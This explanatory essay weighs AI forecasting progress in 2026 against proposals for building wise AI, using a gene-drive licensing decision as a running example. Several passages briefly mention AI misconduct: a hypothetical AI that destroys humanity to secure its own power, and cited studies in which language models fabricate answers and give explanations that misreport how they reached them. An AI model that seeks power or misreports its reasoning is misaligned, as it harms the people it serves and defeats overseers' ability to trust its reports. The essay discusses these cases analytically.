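# Automating wisdom and judgment: what AI could add beyond prediction

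## What is left for AI to do once it forecasts well?

Automating wisdom and judgment means building AI systems that help people choose well, including choosing what to aim for and what to worry about. It is a small research topic compared with AI forecasting, in which systems estimate how likely a stated event is. Most systems in both fields are language models, which learn from large amounts of text and answer in text.

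A government might have to decide whether to license a gene drive against malaria. A gene drive is a genetic change that spreads itself through a wild population, in this case a species of mosquito that carries the disease. The government can ask forecasters how likely it is that malaria deaths will halve within ten years of a release, or that the altered mosquitoes will cross into a neighbouring country. Their answers are predictions, or estimates of how likely a stated outcome is. Each will eventually have a ground truth, a known correct answer that can be used to score the estimate.

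Even with a full set of such numbers, people would still have a lot to settle. They have to draw up the options, which might include a trial on one island or a version of the drive that dies out after a few generations. They have to choose the question, because the minister may be asking about deaths when the harder matter is whether a country may alter its neighbours' wildlife without their consent. They also have to weigh outcomes against each other, such as a thousand lives against the loss of a species, and consider what they may have missed, since no one has asked for the probability of something nobody has thought of. All of this is judgment, which means deciding what outcomes are worth, which options and questions matter, and when a method can be trusted.

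### How well AI forecasts now

On ordinary forecasting questions, AI has caught up with the best people, or very nearly. An AI forecaster is usually a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude running inside a scaffold. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes the scaffold as a program that leads the model through a long research process with prompts, tools and advice on when to create helper agents.

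One test of AI forecasting is the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on a forecasting site. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in late August 2026 AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, with humans in second and third. In September, the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won the contest for the first time, and in October AFP reported that AI systems had taken the top two places.

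Metaculus also compares bots directly with professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). The bots had trailed by 8.9 to 20 points in the four rounds from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, and by 1.25 points in spring 2026. The best human forecasters may still have an edge, since four of the ten professionals finished above every individual bot.

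The other main yardstick is ForecastBench, where the human comparison group is made up of superforecasters, people with an unusually strong record at this kind of question. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap between the two had probably closed. Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) reports that by October the typical superforecaster scored 68.9 and the best AI system 68.8, on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100 and answering 50% to everything scores 50. Harford cautions that the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems are answering different ones now, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty.

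Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that people have lost their lead. It reports that language models have not equalled superforecasters in the firm's client work, though on a small sample, and objects that the Metaculus questions are all short-term. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and de Neufville, on the other side, works with an AI forecasting company, so both have a stake in the answer. *Not So Fast* also cites the professionals' large lead at Metaculus, which fits the 2025 results but not those of 2026. The objection about short horizons seems stronger, because a gene drive's effects could run for decades and a contest that settles within months is weak evidence of skill at that range.

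To decide on the licence, the minister also needs a harder kind of forecast than usual, one that compares malaria deaths with a licence to deaths without one. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls these conditional forecasts. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at them than at ordinary questions, and the experts Alexander spoke to thought AI still trailed top superforecasters on these questions.

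Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose governments tend to license gene drives when malaria is already surging. Licences would then be associated with many deaths, and a forecaster could report this correctly without telling the minister anything about what a licence would cause. One remedy is to forecast many combinations of circumstances and compare those that differ only in the licence. This would exhaust a human team, but an AI system could do it with some extra computing. The institute is testing whether such causal forecasts work in Freeciv, a version of the strategy game Civilization, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

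Forecasts of AI progress are also weak. Alexander notes that in summer 2026, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, within the year, but AI solved one in that time.

These gaps in prediction may well close, but closing them would not add an option to the minister's list. Harford argues that the work of making a forecast is often valuable, as well as the number it produces. He cites research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues in which taking part in forecasting tournaments tended to reduce political polarisation. A minister who gets the probability from a machine skips that work and might lose its benefits.

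### Judgment in an economic model

Economists have a precise version of the split between prediction and judgment. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, start from the standard account of choice under uncertainty, in which a decision-maker solves

$$\max_{x \in X} \int u(x,\theta)\, dF(\theta \mid s)$$

Here $x$ is an action from a list $X$, $\theta$ is the state the world turns out to be in, and $s$ is a prediction. $F(\theta \mid s)$ gives the probability of each state given that prediction, and $u(x,\theta)$ is the payoff of each action in each state. Textbooks take $u$ as known. Agrawal and colleagues assume instead that somebody has to spend time and effort working it out, one pair of action and state at a time. They call that work judgment.

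Their first example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. If the bank knows whether the payment is fraudulent, the choice is easy. If it is unsure, it has to know how bad it would be to turn away an honest customer or to pay a thief, and a better fraud detector does not provide that information.

The simplest form of the model has two states of the world and two actions. The safe action yields $S$ in both states. The risky one yields either $R$ or $r$, with $R > S > r$, and in each state the probability of the better payoff is $v$. For the gene drive, suppose that refusing a licence is worth 0. If the mosquitoes stay inside the country (a 60% chance), licensing is equally likely to be worth 10 or −20. The same is true if they cross the border, since the neighbours might be glad to lose their malaria or furious that nobody asked them.

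With neither prediction nor judgment, licensing is worth −5 on average, so the government refuses. If it then gets a perfect forecast that the mosquitoes will cross, licensing is still equally likely to be worth 10 or −20, an average of −5. The government still refuses, and gains nothing from the forecast. More generally in this set-up, if the safe action is the better bet to begin with, the expected payoff with perfect prediction and no judgment is $S$, the same as with no information.

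Judgment alone does somewhat better. A government that has worked out both payoffs will license only if both are good, since at these odds a good payoff in one state does not make up for a bad one in the other. Both are good one time in four, so the government averages 2.5. With prediction and judgment together, it learns which state it is in and what a licence is worth there. It then licenses half the time and averages 5, before subtracting anything for the time spent thinking.

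The result is this stark because the government in the model starts out knowing nothing about its own payoffs. Real governments know that fewer deaths are better than more, so a forecast helps them. Still, the result seems directionally right for novel decisions, where people have the least idea what an outcome would be worth.

In the two-state model, whether better prediction makes judgment more or less valuable depends on how quickly people can judge. If they judge slowly, prediction and judgment are complements, because a forecast lets people spend their effort on the state that will arise and ignore the other. If they judge quickly enough to work through both states beforehand, better judgment reduces the value of the forecast. Agrawal and colleagues also consider a world with many states, only some of which a machine can identify in advance. In that world, each additional state the machine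 can identify raises the return to better judgment. If that version is more realistic, good judgment should become more valuable as AI forecasters improve.

Two of the model's assumptions matter a great deal for what AI could add. The first is that only people can judge, because an AI had no way to work out the preferences in people's heads. That was reasonable in a 2017 conference paper, but a language model today will give an opinion on almost any trade-off, and the question now is whether the opinion is any good. The second assumption, which is easier to miss, is that the lists of actions and states are complete from the start. Finding the island trial, or noticing that the neighbours' consent is at stake, therefore falls outside judgment as the economists define it.

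### The 2024 competition on automating wisdom

In April 2024, Owen Cotton-Barratt and AI Impacts, a group that researches the long-run effects of AI, called for work on this wider area in *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. They used "wisdom" to mean roughly thinking and planning that avoids large-scale errors, and "philosophy" to mean thinking through questions whose answers nobody can observe. Both are therefore harder to test than forecasting, where predictions can eventually be checked against what happened.

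The suggested questions came in four categories:

- **Automation of wisdom:** what the good thinking consists of, what traps await thinking that is smart but unwise, and how anyone could measure it.
- **Automation of philosophy:** which kinds of philosophy language models do well or badly. One idea was a "science of philosophy" that would try models on questions new to them while the testers hold back the ground truth.
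- **Thinking ahead:** which parts of the research AI could take over in time, and which would still need people.
- **Ecosystems:** which institutions should do the work, and what would entitle voters and officials to trust wise advice from an AI system.

Cotton-Barratt listed four kinds of error that such work might prevent. First, people act unwisely in ways that others could have predicted and that they later regret, and AI will put them in situations where experience is little help. Second, people make philosophical errors with practical results, for instance about whether AI systems are conscious or have rights. Third, AI agents could act unwisely. The announcement's extreme example, an existential risk, is a system that wipes out humanity to secure its own power and on later reflection wishes it had not. Fourth, AI systems that in effect run the world could make philosophical errors,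 for instance about acausal trade, a proposed form of cooperation between parties who cannot communicate and can only reason about what the other would do. Engaging in it if it makes no sense, or declining if it does, could be a very large mistake.

An obvious objection is that all this work just makes AI more capable. Cotton-Barratt partly conceded this ("Maybe!") but replied that, at a given level of general ability, a system's wisdom could keep up or lag behind. The worry was that machines might be able to automate clever actions before wise ones. Nobody had shown that such a lag was likely, and the announcement called for more analysis of the question.

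The competition drew 90 entries. The organizers had planned a first prize of $10,000, a second of $5,000 and smaller awards, including one for the best entry in each category. AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* explains that the judges agreed more about which four entries were best than about their order, and found that many entries fit more than one category. They therefore used the original $25,000 to give the top four a total of $20,000 and ten runners-up $500 each. Rudolf Laine received $7,000 for essays on what wisdom is and how AI may change its value, Thane Ruthenis $6,000 for an attempt to define wisdom and philosophy formally, Chris Leong $4,000 for essays on training wise AI, and Gabriel Recchia $3,000 for a proposal to build datasets of the relevant skills.

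The judges published criticism along with praise, and their closing remarks suggest that the field was at an early stage. Bradford Saad, a philosopher then at Oxford, became more convinced that big theoretical insights into automating philosophy would be extremely hard to reach, and more hopeful about narrower work. David Manley, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, grew more optimistic that AI systems could be made wise, but also more hesitant about wanting this. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI research company Elicit, wanted work that clarifies the concepts, is soundly argued, and connects to experiments or working systems. He estimated that the average essay did one to one and a half of these three things. He added that no essay seemed to directly address some of the announcement's questions, especially those on planning ahead and on institutions.

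## What do proposals for wise AI mean by wisdom?

Cotton-Barratt defined wisdom as thinking and planning that is good at avoiding large-scale errors. This describes what wisdom achieves but not how to achieve it. His example of being smart but not wise is a plan whose steps each follow cleverly from the step before, but which ends up working against its original goal. His example of wisdom is noticing that an old ontology, the set of categories in which people describe a problem, contained a bad assumption. Developers need a more specific account, because it is hard to train a system to avoid large errors without some idea of which kind of thinking avoids them. Proposals differ quite a lot on what that thinking is, and at least one describes a machine that its own author thinks nobody should build yet.

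### Older accounts from philosophy and psychology

Aristotle's practical wisdom, or *phronesis*, is the ability to deliberate well about what makes for a good life in general, not just about health or strength. Aristotle thought the philosophers Thales and Anaxagoras lacked it because they knew remarkable things but not what was good for them. He also held that nobody can be practically wise without being good, which implies that a wise machine would need good aims as well as sound reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026) contrasts this with Dennis Whitcomb's view that a deeply evil person could be wise. Whitcomb also imagines someone who is too depressed to want a good life but whose advice is still worth taking. The usual reply is that wisdom is among the highest virtues and so cannot coexist with evil, but this comes close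 to settling the question by definition.

Another old account starts from Socrates, whom the oracle at Delphi called the wisest of men and who concluded that the others only thought they knew things. In its simplest form, the theory is that people are wise to the extent that they believe they are not. A machine could easily meet this standard by disclaiming wisdom in every answer, but that wouldn't make it wise, because many people who think they are unwise are right. Humility may be necessary for wisdom, but it isn't enough for deciding what to do.

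Stephen Grimm's 2015 account is more demanding. A wise person has to know what is good or important for well-being, where they stand relative to it, and a strategy for getting it. An AI adviser that met an adapted version of these conditions would have to know a good deal about its user, as well as about human life in general. It is hard to decide how specific this knowledge should be. Knowing how to open an emergency airway matters greatly for well-being, but it seems odd to think that learning the procedure makes a doctor wiser.

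Some philosophers treat wisdom as a skill, like a firefighter's ability to judge how a fire will behave, rather than as a list of things a wise person knows. But people need feedback to develop a skill, and they seldom find out whether they got a moral question right. A machine that learns from feedback would have the same problem.

Psychologists have looked for definitions of wisdom that they can study empirically. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) describes two influential ones. The Berlin model defines wisdom as expertise in important and difficult matters of life. This expertise combines knowledge, for instance of human nature, with sensitivity to context, uncertainty and differences in people's values. Balance Theory puts more weight on the purpose of the expertise. In this theory, wise people use their knowledge for the common good, balancing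 their own interests against those of others and society, and the short term against the long term. *Wisdom* (Grossmann, 2024) likewise includes ethical principles in its definition, along with humility, reflection and emotional control.

The philosopher Jason Swartwood doubts that psychologists are measuring what philosophers mean by practical wisdom. He argues that wisdom is an ideal of how people ought to decide, and that empirical research alone cannot establish what that ideal is. This seems right. A questionnaire can show that people who consider several viewpoints also tend to cooperate, but someone still has to argue that good decisions require this.

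### Problems that nobody can calculate

Johnson and colleagues, a group of psychologists and computer scientists, think that the rival theories hide a common function. Wisdom, for them, is a set of abilities for handling intractable problems, meaning problems that analytic methods such as optimisation cannot solve. They distinguish seven ways in which a problem can be intractable. The gene drive from the previous section could plausibly run into all of them:

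| Kind of intractability | What goes wrong | In the gene drive decision |
|---|---|---|
| Incommensurable | Values have no common scale | Lives saved against a species lost |
| Transformative | The outcome changes what people want | Citizens used to altered wildlife may stop minding it |
| Radically uncertain | Nobody can list the outcomes | Unforeseen effects on other species |
| Chaotic | Small initial differences grow | A few insects carried over a border by the wind |
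| Nonstationary | The underlying process keeps changing | Mosquitoes evolve resistance |
| Out of distribution | The case is far outside experience | Ordinary insect releases did not spread themselves |
| Computationally explosive | The best answer takes too long to compute | Every possible schedule of releases across thousands of villages |

People handle such problems with what Johnson and colleagues call object-level strategies, which produce candidate answers. Many are heuristics, rules of thumb that use little of the available information, such as "avoid the worst case". Using less information can help because a complicated analysis may fit the quirks of past cases and fail on a new one. People also use formal procedures, such as risk scores, and narrative thinking, in which they build a causal story of the situation from experience and analogy.

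People have many strategies, and the strategies conflict. For example, "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both decent advice. Wisdom therefore also needs metacognition (monitoring and steering one's own thinking). Johnson and colleagues describe three metacognitive processes: seeking the inputs a strategy needs, resolving conflicts between strategies, and checking whether the result is plausible before acting on it.

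Six metacognitive strategies inform these processes. Three mainly concern knowledge: intellectual humility (being aware of what one does and doesn't know), scenario flexibility (considering different ways things could unfold) and context adaptability (seeing how a situation resembles or differs from others). The other three are more social: perspective seeking (drawing on other people's views), epistemic deference (being willing to accept their expertise) and viewpoint balancing (recognising and integrating conflicting interests).

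The paper's example is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist with a patient whose symptoms puzzle her. She could follow the rule "trust your judgment" or the rule "trust knowledgeable experts". She first recognises that she doesn't understand the symptoms (humility) and that her usual methods may not apply. She then asks a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better (perspective seeking). She defers to him only after considering whether something unusual about this patient makes his knowledge less relevant (context adaptability). An AI system that knew as much cardiology but skipped these steps would presumably have given a confident textbook answer.

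Johnson and colleagues think current AI is weakest at this sort of metacognition. They cite studies, mostly from 2024 and 2025, in which language models made up answers instead of admitting ignorance and misjudged both their own abilities and the strength of their evidence. Some of that has probably improved, since forecasting as well as the best humans is hard without a fair sense of how strong one's evidence is. But forecasting questions come already defined, and noticing that a question is badly posed, or that an expert's experience doesn't apply, is a different skill.

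A more serious objection is that a con artist could have all six strategies. Con artists know the limits of what they know, imagine how things might go wrong and study their victims' point of view. Johnson and colleagues concede that metacognition is not the whole of wisdom, and that most psychological models also include concern for others. They reply that people with wise metacognition tend to care more about the common good. They also suggest that caring may benefit even selfish people if they deal with the same partners repeatedly or have a reputation to protect. But this evidence is about humans, and an AI system that doesn't depend on other people's goodwill might acquire the metacognition without the concern for others.

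Johnson and colleagues would make AI safer partly by giving it the right strategies "rather than the 'right' values". They argue that people disagree about values and that fixing today's values in machines could stall moral progress. One strategy they suggest is a bias toward inaction when an act might be harmful under any of several conflicting human norms. But choosing which norms to include requires a judgment about values.

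### Laine on experience that others have already distilled

Rudolf Laine, whose essays won the largest prize in the AI Impacts competition, places much of wisdom in what people inherit. The central distinction, which comes from a post by the writer Beren called *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation*, is between two ways of solving a problem. Direct optimisation means searching through the alternatives on the spot. Given a chess position $x$, a program searches a set of moves $A$ and plays the one with the highest expected reward $r$:

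$$f(x) = \arg\max_{a \in A} r(x,a)$$

Amortised optimisation means applying what has already been learned from past data and computation. The program plays $g_{\phi}(x)$, where $g$ is a function whose parameters $\phi$ come from earlier training on a large record of games. Because the heavy computation was done during training, each new answer requires little.

Laine describes a wise person as someone who is good at using the products of past optimisation to make new things, including plans and decisions. One of Laine's examples of such a product is the arrow of the Fuegians, an indigenous people of South America. Making one takes 14 steps, seven tools and six materials. No individual could have invented the process, which people refined and passed on over generations. Laine thinks a good proverb and a researcher's feel for promising projects work similarly. Laine does not claim that this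 definition covers everything people call wisdom, and explicitly leaves out moral goodness.

A machine would then mainly need a large store of experience and good judgment about when to apply it. Language models already have such a store, distilled from huge amounts of human writing.

Laine also offers a simple model of when inherited solutions matter. Let $D(t)$ be the amount of direct optimisation that people do at time $t$, and let $w$ be the fraction of its results that remains relevant as time passes. The stock of usable results is

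$$A(t) = \int_{-\infty}^{t} D(s)\, w(t-s)\, ds$$

The ratio $A/D$ measures how much accumulated solutions matter compared with fresh thinking. If $D$ grows exponentially at rate $g$ and old results lose relevance at rate $k$, the ratio settles at $1/(g+k)$. Suppose thinking grows by 2% a year and old results lose 3% of their relevance a year. Accumulated solutions would then equal 20 years of thinking at the current rate. If AI raised growth to 20% a year, they would eventually equal a little over four years.

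Wisdom in Laine's sense matters less when change is fast, which fits the observation that the young once asked the old for advice and parents now ask their children about technology. It still matters under steady exponential growth, because the ratio stays above zero. If the growth rate itself kept rising, the ratio would keep falling toward zero, and Laine accepts that the model is less useful just after a very fast jump in AI's abilities.

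The ratio is also higher for small actors. A single country does only a small part of the world's fresh thinking but can copy most of the results. For instance, it can set up a central bank because successful countries have one, without working out the case for central banks.

David Manley, one of the judges, accepts that wise people often use inherited solutions but denies that this makes them wise. In comments published by AI Impacts, he contrasts two people who use a traditional method of making arrows. One knows that generations of arrow-makers have succeeded with it and that a new design would probably be worse, while the other copies it out of superstition. Both rely on amortised optimisation, but only the first is being wise. Manley adds that many ideas survive because they spread easily, which is no evidence that they benefit anyone. He distinguishes wise from unwise uses of a practice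 by whether the person explicitly checks where it came from and whether it still applies.

Laine's best counterexample is manioc, a root that slowly poisons people who eat it without preparing it by a long traditional process. A sceptic who simplified the process might fall ill twenty years later and never learn why. The people who keep to the tradition can't explain the process, but they have seen that those who follow traditions tend to do well. Laine thinks this is a respectable use of induction, even if they couldn't describe it that way.

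Both of them seem partly right. People can have good reasons for trusting a practice without knowing why it works, and the manioc eaters arguably do. Manley's objection rules out trusting a practice without either such reasons or an understanding of why it works. This suggests that an AI adviser's unexplained recommendation could still deserve some weight if users could inspect the record behind it. That record will be thinnest for new problems, where people may want advice most.

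### Ruthenis on heuristics about heuristics

*Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* (Ruthenis, 2024) starts from cases in which a clever argument goes wrong. In one, someone with an early appointment is reading at 1 a.m. and reasons that another fifteen minutes won't matter. This is true each time they repeat it, but they are still reading at 6.40 a.m. In another, a pacifist is offered $1 million for each pill they take, and each pill raises their willingness to kill by 1%. Ten pills seem harmless, and the money could go to charity, but after taking them the pacifist will be more willing to kill and may find the next ten acceptable too.

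In each case, wise reasoning begins with a plan that looks right. It then considers what class of plans this one belongs to, and predicts how plans of that class actually turn out. Ruthenis writes an ordinary heuristic as $Y \to X$, which leads from an outcome $Y$ that someone wants to the actions $X$ that should cause it. Wisdom has the form

$$(Y \to X) \to Y$$

It takes the heuristic itself as input and predicts the outcome of following it. For the reader, $Y$ is how rested they will be in the morning, and it predicts that following "fifteen more minutes" leads to no sleep.

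A machine built on this account would need a model of its own methods and how they tend to fail, but it might not need long experience. Ruthenis thinks people usually store such lessons as habits and common sense, and that a sufficiently powerful reasoner could instead work them out explicitly. Aristotle would presumably disagree, since he thought practical wisdom needed experience of life. Manley considers this account more precise than Laine's because it helps explain why GPT-1, an early language model made of amortised optimisation, was not wise.

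The checking has no natural end. People can overuse the habit of asking how similar plans have fared, and they then need another heuristic to tell when a plan really is an exception. Ruthenis acknowledges this problem and calls parts of the formal model shaky. The account also doesn't cover which aims to pursue. Ruthenis expects very capable AI systems to become wise because wisdom makes plans work better, but a system ordered to earn as much money as possible would then pursue money wisely, with no reason to question the order unless someone had designed it to.

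Philosophy gets a separate definition. For Ruthenis, it is the work of deriving new ontologies, which split part of the world into pieces that people can study mostly separately. The essay's example of a bad ontology is the old theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. Some materials lose weight when they burn and metals gain it, so phlogiston had to have positive mass in some experiments and negative mass in others. A good ontology works across cases without such repairs. In the formal version, which borrows from the researcher John Wentworth, the right high-level concept $H$ makes the low-level details $L_i$ approximately independent of each other:

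$$P(L \mid H) = \prod_i P(L_i \mid H)$$

Once someone knows that two objects are trees, for instance, the details of one should reveal little more about the other.

In 2024 Ruthenis thought that language models could only apply concepts that humans had already worked out, and so could not do philosophy on their own. That now looks too confident, because AI has since solved one of the Millennium Problems, as Alexander reported. A proof need not involve new concepts, but it would be surprising if systems capable of such a proof could never produce a new concept.

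Manley, one of the judges, thought that Ruthenis had described only one thing philosophers do and one thing wise people do. Theoretical physicists also look for new ontologies, for example when they ask whether strings are fundamental, but they are doing physics, not philosophy. Saad thought the definition of philosophy was too narrow and the essay not cautious enough. Linh Chi Nguyen, a judge who works on how AI systems make decisions, thought that many claims in the draft lacked arguments, and Ruthenis revised it before publication. These criticisms weaken the account of philosophy more than the account of wisdom, since heuristics about heuristics could be an important part of wisdom without being all of it.

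### Delaney's case against wise AI

Delaney (2024), in *Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'*, objects that the competition's definition barely separates wisdom from good thinking, since a careful logistics expert also avoids large errors. Delaney thinks intuition sets wisdom apart, and defines wisdom as "the ability to intuitively form good views about important topics".

Delaney likens wisdom to the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The policy network suggests strong moves almost instantly, without giving reasons for them, while another part of the program searches through possible continuations. People often can't explain their judgments either. Someone can easily say that a stranger seems suspicious but may not know why, and the reasons they give afterwards may not be the real ones.

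If AI systems came to have better intuitions than people, users would have to take those intuitions on faith at a time when nobody could be sure of the systems' aims. Delaney would therefore rather build what the essay calls a Peter Singer AI, after the moral philosopher, which works out the implications of shared moral intuitions step by step. The alternative is a Dalai Lama AI, whose many insights nobody can check. People would keep supplying the moral intuitions, at least until they had strong grounds to trust the systems.

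This argument fails against wise AI in general because it applies to only one conception of wisdom. It does apply to Laine's, which associates wisdom with what is hard to verify. But Ruthenis thinks that people can work out wise heuristics explicitly, and Manley makes transparent reasoning a condition of wisdom. Johnson and colleagues expect wiser AI to be easier to explain, because justifying a decision takes metacognition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a wise person should be able to advise others, which takes more than a knack for deciding well.

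This reply does not answer Delaney's worry about explanations. Johnson and colleagues cite studies in which language models, asked for their reasoning, gave accounts that did not match how they had reached their answers. According to one theory of the human mind, people do much the same, and their explanations are at best useful reconstructions. If that also holds for AI, a system could pass every test of wise explanation without revealing its actual reasons. The Peter Singer AI would be no safer in this respect, because it too would have to report its reasoning truthfully.

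### The accounts applied to one licence

Suppose the minister considering the gene drive finds an old rule requiring a five-year island trial before any new organism is released into the wild. Nobody in the ministry remembers why the rule exists. An analysis shows that skipping the trial would save 20,000 lives, and the minister asks an AI adviser whether to skip it.

An adviser with only Socratic humility would do no more than admit that it doesn't know. One built on Balance Theory would ask who bears the risk, including neighbouring countries and later generations. Johnson and colleagues' adviser would treat the rule and the analysis as conflicting strategies. It would consult ecologists and the neighbouring countries, imagine that the release had gone badly and consider why, before deciding which strategy suited the case.

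Laine's account favours the trial at first, because a rule that has lasted decades may contain a lesson that nobody wrote down. But the ministry may have developed the rule for organisms that stay where people put them, and an island might not contain a gene drive. Manley would want someone to find out where the rule came from before giving it much weight. Ruthenis's adviser would look at what happened in earlier cases when officials dropped a safeguard because the numbers favoured doing so. It might also notice that "release" is a poor category if it covers both sterile insects and genes that spread themselves. Delaney would reject any adviser that reported only a strong feeling about the trial, even if its feelings had been right before.

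The accounts disagree most sharply over advice without reasons, which Laine would sometimes accept and Delaney, for now, would not. They also differ on whether wisdom requires good aims. If the minister cares only about re-election, an adviser that is wise in Laine's or Ruthenis's sense could help with that very effectively, but Aristotle would deny that it was wise.

The accounts agree more about method. Except for the bare Socratic theory and Delaney's definition, every account of how a wise person thinks involves judging whether a way of thinking suits the case before relying on it. Psychologists call this metacognition. Ruthenis's formula includes it, and Laine's account needs it to determine which lessons of the past still apply. Delaney wants the same check but would have people do it, so the AI has to show its reasoning.

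## Is civilization's power growing faster than its wisdom?

The main argument for wise AI is older than AI. It holds that people have gained the power to do enormous damage without getting much better at avoiding it. Step by step, it runs roughly like this:

1. Technology raises the damage that one mistake can do.
2. People's capacity to avoid such mistakes grows more slowly.
3. So the risk of catastrophe stays high until that capacity catches up.
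4. So raising wisdom lowers the risk for good.

There is good evidence that technology makes the worst mistakes more harmful. Showing that wisdom lags behind is much harder, and the two conclusions about risk need assumptions that the argument's defenders mostly don't state.

### What its defenders mean by wisdom

In *Knowledge and Wisdom*, written in the early 1950s, the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that his age surpassed all others in knowledge but had not grown correspondingly wiser. For Russell, wisdom starts with a sense of proportion, or giving every important factor its due weight. It also requires choosing good ends and having some impartiality towards things remote in time or space. Skill helps people achieve their purposes, so it makes them more harmful when those purposes are bad.

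Russell gives two examples. Physicists studied the atom out of curiosity and gave "powerful lunatics" the means of destroying the human race. Doctors cut infant deaths so far that, Russell believed, food ran short and living standards fell in the most populous parts of the world. The medical example looks weak now. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) reports that 19 in 20 people lived in extreme poverty before the Industrial Revolution, compared with one in ten when he wrote, and that people were escaping it faster than ever.

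Nicholas Maxwell (2017), in *The Crisis of Our Times, and What to Do about It*, also defines wisdom by its ends, as the capacity and effort to realise what is of value for oneself and others. He thinks lack of wisdom mattered little before modern science because people couldn't do much damage, and he blames universities for pursuing knowledge without asking what it is for. He traces climate change, nuclear weapons and mass extinction to "science in a world without wisdom". These examples show that powerful tools have done harm, but not that wiser people would have avoided it.

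Jonas (1973), in *Technology and Responsibility*, gives a reason to expect wisdom to lag behind power. The knowledge that lets people act grows faster than the knowledge that lets them predict the results. The effects of their actions also accumulate, so each generation acts in new conditions where past experience is of little use. Jonas thought that wisdom includes knowing what is truly valuable, and that modern people had stopped believing there was any such value to know. He recommended restraint as the second-best option for people who cannot see where their actions lead. He described the gap as people's power to act exceeding their powers to foresee, evaluate and judge. AI forecasters might improve foresight without improving evaluation or judgment.

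The astronomer Carl Sagan (1994), in *Pale Blue Dot*, asked for consideration and foresight, along with political institutions fit to handle dangerous technology. His best example is asteroid deflection, since anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. Sagan put the average time between civilization-threatening impacts at about 200,000 years, and thought a tyrant or a careless technician could misuse the technology far sooner. He therefore wanted people to track asteroids but wait decades, probably centuries, before learning to move them. (NASA changed the orbit of a small one in 2022.)

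Ord says humanity lacks the maturity, coordination and foresight to avoid mistakes it could never recover from. He is the only one of the five to estimate the danger numerically. His best guess is that the risk of human extinction or unrecoverable collapse was about one in a hundred in the twentieth century. He puts existential risk, which also includes other permanent losses of humanity's potential, at about one in six for this century. He expects it to keep rising if power continues to outgrow wisdom.

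### Does wisdom really lag behind?

Nuclear weapons are strong evidence that mistakes have become more dangerous. By the early 1950s, Ord writes, a single thermonuclear bomb held more energy than all the explosives of the Second World War. In October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American warship dropped warning charges on a Soviet submarine that had lost radio contact. The submarine's captain thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to ready a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. On the other three submarines in the group, those two could have fired, but this one happened to carry the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused.

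Ord estimates a 10 to 50% chance that the crisis would have become a nuclear war. He adds that it is far from certain such a war would have ended civilization, so the crisis shows that one mistake could kill a vast number of people, but perhaps not everyone.

The claim that wisdom grows more slowly than power is harder to test because the two have no common unit. Explosive energy can be measured in joules, but wisdom has no obvious unit at all. An indirect test is whether risk is rising, as it should be if power is growing faster than wisdom. But nobody can observe the risk of extinction directly. Ord's figures are rough guesses that already reflect his view that wisdom has lagged, so using them to support that view would be circular.

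Another approach is to look at what people did when they could have made a terrible mistake. The Cuban crisis gives mixed evidence. Arkhipov judged well, and so did President Kennedy, who had agreed in advance to attack Cuba if the Soviets shot down an American spy plane but changed his mind when they did. But American leaders did not know that the Soviets had over 90 tactical nuclear weapons on the island for use against an invasion, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, could not fully control his forces there. Despite the wisdom of some individuals, the systems around them were so fragile that a great deal depended on which submarine Arkhipov boarded. Near misses are also a biased sample, because nobody would be left to record a decision that destroyed civilization.

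The response to ozone depletion is a better example of human wisdom. Chemists adopted CFCs as refrigerants because they were inert and non-toxic. They overlooked that inert molecules would survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where they break up and release chlorine that destroys ozone. A few scientists noticed the problem, and governments signed a treaty in 1987. In 1994 Sagan wrote that production had almost stopped, though he thought it would take about a century to know whether the world had avoided real harm. People acted on a warning before the worst had happened, but they were also lucky that someone looked and that other refrigerants were possible.

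Ending smallpox was a different kind of success, because people had known the danger for centuries. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, after a campaign that both Cold War superpowers supported. Yet the Soviet Union, which donated vaccine to the campaign, also developed smallpox as a weapon. A civilization can evidently be wise and reckless about the same virus at the same time, so its wisdom is probably not a single quantity.

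Wisdom has probably grown. Ord describes large moral gains over the last two centuries, including wider recognition of the rights of women, children and minorities, which is in tension with his statement that wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all". A narrower version of the claim seems more defensible. People are fairly good at dealing with a hazard once they have seen it and have an alternative, but they have less experience to guide them when a hazard is new, and some new hazards allow no second try.

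### Would more wisdom make people safe for good?

Even if wisdom does lag, risk could fall for other reasons. Sagan hoped for settlements on other planets, so that no single disaster could kill everyone. EA Forum's *Time of perils* reports Carl Shulman's view that the risk will probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives, partly because wealth and technology will protect people from natural disasters. Leopold Aschenbrenner has a formal model in which existential risk at time $t$ is

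$$\delta_t = \bar{\delta}\, C_t^{\epsilon} H_t^{-\beta}$$

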